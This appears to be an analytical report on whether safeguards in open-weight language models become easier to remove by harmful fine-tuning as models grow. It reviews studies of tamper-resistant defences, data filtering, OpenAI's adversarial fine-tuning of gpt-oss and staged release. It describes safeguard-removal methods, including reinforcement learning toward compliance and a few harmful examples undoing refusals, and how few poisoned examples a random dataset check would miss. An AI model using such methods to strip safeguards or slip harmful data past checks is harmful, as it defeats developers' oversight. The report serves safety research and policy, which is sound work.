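| Model size | b = −0.1 | b = −0.3 | b = −0.5 |
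|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 794 | 501 | 316 |
| 100 billion | 631 | 251 | 100 |
| 1,000 billion | 501 | 126 | 32 |

This table shows only how much the restoration cost would change with model size for a given value of b, and no measured exponent justifies using it as a forecast. Bowen and colleagues measured a gain in score rather than a cost, Anil and colleagues did not publish their models' sizes, and Glarou and Jaggi's largest model is only about as big as the smallest one in the table. The projection also assumes that only size changes as models grow a thousandfold, but developers also change their data, architecture and post-training between generations.

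The computation needed would still rise with model size. Even at b = −0.5, the largest model in the table would require about 32 times as much as the smallest.

### Testing at the released size

Researchers often develop safeguards on small models because the experiments cost less. If b is −0.3, a safeguard that withstands 1,000 examples in a 1-billion-parameter model would withstand only about 250 in a model a hundred times larger, so the small-model result would overstate its durability fourfold. Developers could correct for this by testing several small models and extrapolating, but they would have to assume that the trend continues. Testing the model they plan to release avoids that assumption.

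However, the length of the attack may matter more than the size of the test model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (*A Few Steps Further*, 2026) applied six published defenses against harmful fine-tuning to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability along the way. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended with a harmfulness score within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

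The count of 72 out of 72 somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes any increase in harmfulness, however small. One defense kept harmfulness low throughout in one of the four models. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which would make the model less useful to an attacker. But in most runs the defense only delayed the return of harmful behavior. A short attack on a model of the released size could therefore mislead a developer more than a long attack on a smaller one.

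Another reason to test at the released size doesn't depend on b. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares the dangerous capabilities of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models before and after their safeguards are removed. The difference, which the paper calls the safety gap, grew with model size because larger models were much more capable without safeguards. Even if restoration took the same number of examples at every size, testing a small model would underestimate what an attacker gains from a larger one.

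Similar advice applies to closed models that customers can fine-tune through a company's service. *Data Poisoning in LLMs*, another version of the 24-model study by Bowen and colleagues, urges leading companies to attack their own fine-tuning services thoroughly before opening them to the public.

### Weaker safeguards on more capable open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies. If restoration cost falls with size, larger open-weight models will have stronger suppressed abilities and safeguards that are easier to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, advise developers to estimate the safety gap before training, when they can still change the model's size and their investment in safety. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organization, wrote the framework with the Chinese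 developer Z.AI.

Current safeguards are not very durable to begin with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews attempts to make post-training safeguards resist tampering. Researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defense, even the best withstand only around several hundred fine-tuning steps, and the more durable defenses tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

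The two sets of figures may be closer than they look, because one counts examples and the other counts steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples. But the independent tests deserve more weight, since the testers had no stake in the defense and could try attacks its designers had not considered. The review shows that current safeguards are weak, but it doesn't support any particular value of b because it doesn't report how their resistance changes with model size.

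A falling restoration cost would strengthen the case for filtering or suppression during pretraining, because fine-tuning can't simply reactivate something the model never learned. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defenses now available, based partly on the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.

Faster learning in larger models could weaken filtering as well as post-training. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering. Suppose a filter catches 99% of a million documents on a dangerous subject and misses 10,000. A large model that needs 5,000 documents to learn the subject would learn it from those, while a small model that needs 20,000 would not.

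According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for narrower scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity and refusing harmful requests. Filtering is also hard to apply when dangerous and useful abilities overlap, as in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows that mildly filtering pretraining data may achieve very little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological content from the model's pretraining data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had about twice as much biology-related pretraining data. After both models were trained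 not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

This comparison doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter tried to remove nearly everything on the subject. A model can learn a field from half of a large collection, especially if many documents repeat the same facts. Knowing only that a developer filtered the data is therefore not enough to draw a conclusion about durability.

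Search tools may weaken filtering further by supplying the missing information. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field might search for information on it less effectively, as human beginners do, but they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would still provide some protection when a model has web access.

### Whether post-training masks dispositions

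A restoration cost that falls with model size would fit the view that post-training masks a model's underlying behavioral tendencies instead of changing them. Post-training might mask less of what a larger model learned in pretraining. But the cost would also fall if larger models simply learn everything faster.

A falling restoration cost would be only weak evidence for the masking view. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the masking view a 50% chance of being true. They expect the cost to fall with probability 0.8 if the view is true, and with probability 0.7 if it is false, because of faster learning. Seeing the cost fall should then raise their confidence in masking to only about 53%. A falling relearning ratio would be stronger evidence. If the two probabilities for that result were 0.6 and 0.2, their confidence should rise to 75%.

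*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) raises another problem with treating restoration that takes little training as a sign of what a model is really like. It reports that when harmful fine-tuning had compromised models' safety training, training them on a single safety example fully restored their safe behavior without reducing their usefulness.

This result shows that a little training can restore safe behavior, while Qi and colleagues used ten examples to undo refusals in similar models. Together, these findings suggest that a post-trained model can respond either safely or harmfully, and that a little training changes which it does. If so, a falling restoration cost would mean that larger models switch more easily. It wouldn't show that either behavior is the model's true disposition, since both can be brought out with little training.

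### Who trains last

If larger models learn from fewer examples in general, developers can also correct them with fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues found that one example was enough in five models, regardless of model size or the number of earlier harmful examples. Because one is the minimum, this result can't show whether the number needed falls with size, but it suggests that correction can already take about as few examples as possible.

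If a model's safety behavior can be restored with little training, whoever trains the model last benefits. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can add safety training after the customer's data and before anyone uses the result. Developers who accidentally weaken an open model's safety can make the same repair. Tse and colleagues warn that such accidents can happen even with harmless, widely used datasets. The developers have to notice the damage first, but they have good reason to fix it.

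An attacker who holds the weights will not make the repair. Zloczower and colleagues describe the two sides as structurally unequal because the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every later update. Even if both sides need only a tenth as many examples in a larger model, the attacker still trains last and can counter any extra training by the defender with more training.

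The defender could try to prepare the model for later training by others. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defenses of this kind and found two main strategies. The first is to try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior during an attack, for example by simulating a short attack and training the model to keep refusing afterward. The second is to let the model learn the behavior but make its general ability collapse as it does, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

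Both strategies assume a limited attack. A developer can simulate one or more harmful training steps, or protect the model against small changes to its weights, but neither method ensures protection against attacks that go further. If larger models change more with each example, they might move beyond the protected range after fewer examples, which would be a reason to expect these defenses to weaken with size. Zloczower and colleagues' experiments don't test this because they used models of nearly the same size.

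### When restoration is already cheap

For open-weight models, a further fall in restoration cost may make little practical difference. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". If he is right, what a model can do without its safeguards matters far more to an attacker than whether restoring a behavior at 1,000 billion parameters is projected to take 501 examples or 32.

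Only one skilled team also has to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result before other people can download it without doing any fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The restoration cost for most people who misuse a popular model may therefore be zero, whatever it was for the first team.

Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits this risk mainly to well-resourced groups. This barrier would rise with model size even if the number of examples needed fell. It is weaker against people who only have to run a version that others have already modified.

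The deflationary view is persuasive for determined attackers who have the weights. It is less persuasive for accidents and for fine-tuning services, where the number of examples affects whether anyone notices them. If restoring a behavior takes 501 harmful examples, they make up about 5% of a customer's 10,000-example dataset, and a check of a few hundred random examples would almost certainly find some. If it takes 32, they make up 0.32%, and a random sample of 200 would miss all of them about half the time.

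The view would also lose force if filtering or suppression during pretraining made restoration expensive enough to stop some attackers.

### How developers test open-weight releases

Wallace and colleagues largely adopted the deflationary view in OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss. They assumed that attackers could remove refusals and asked how dangerous the model would be afterward. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They tested the larger and more capable of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters, using a checkpoint from near the end of its training.

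The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell close to zero, and the model kept its general ability. Because they wanted to find the worst case, the researchers didn't look for the least training that would work, so the study doesn't give a restoration cost. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, where it had access to a web browser, and in computer security.

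A released model's score can be misleading. On a biology test that called for long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to respond. After the extra training, it did better than the human experts used for comparison, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

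Overall, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. It scored higher than o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a point. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the threshold even after adversarial fine-tuning. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

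Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's decision to release the model. But the conclusion depends on the models available in mid-2025 and can't be applied to a more capable release.

Few other developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example in public. Casper and colleagues write in the August 2026 version of their review that they know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also point out that researchers have no standard procedure for such tests, so developers could choose attacks that their safeguards happen to withstand.

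Tse and colleagues go further and recommend requiring these tests before any frontier open-weight release. They want developers to try a wide range of modifications, including merging the model with others and compressing its weights, and to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training. They also argue for stricter capability limits on open models than on closed ones, because the developer can't add controls after release. The framework carries more weight than advice from outside the industry because Z.AI helped write it, but it is a set of recommendations, not a record of tests.

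Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then more users got access, and Z.AI released the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar approach for its Inkling models. It combines safety testing and staged releases with research on whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

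Staged release has an advantage if behaviors are easier to both suppress and restore in larger models. While the weights are private, the developer still does the final round of training and can correct problems that testers find, perhaps with very few examples. After the developer publishes the weights, a correction protects only the users who install it.
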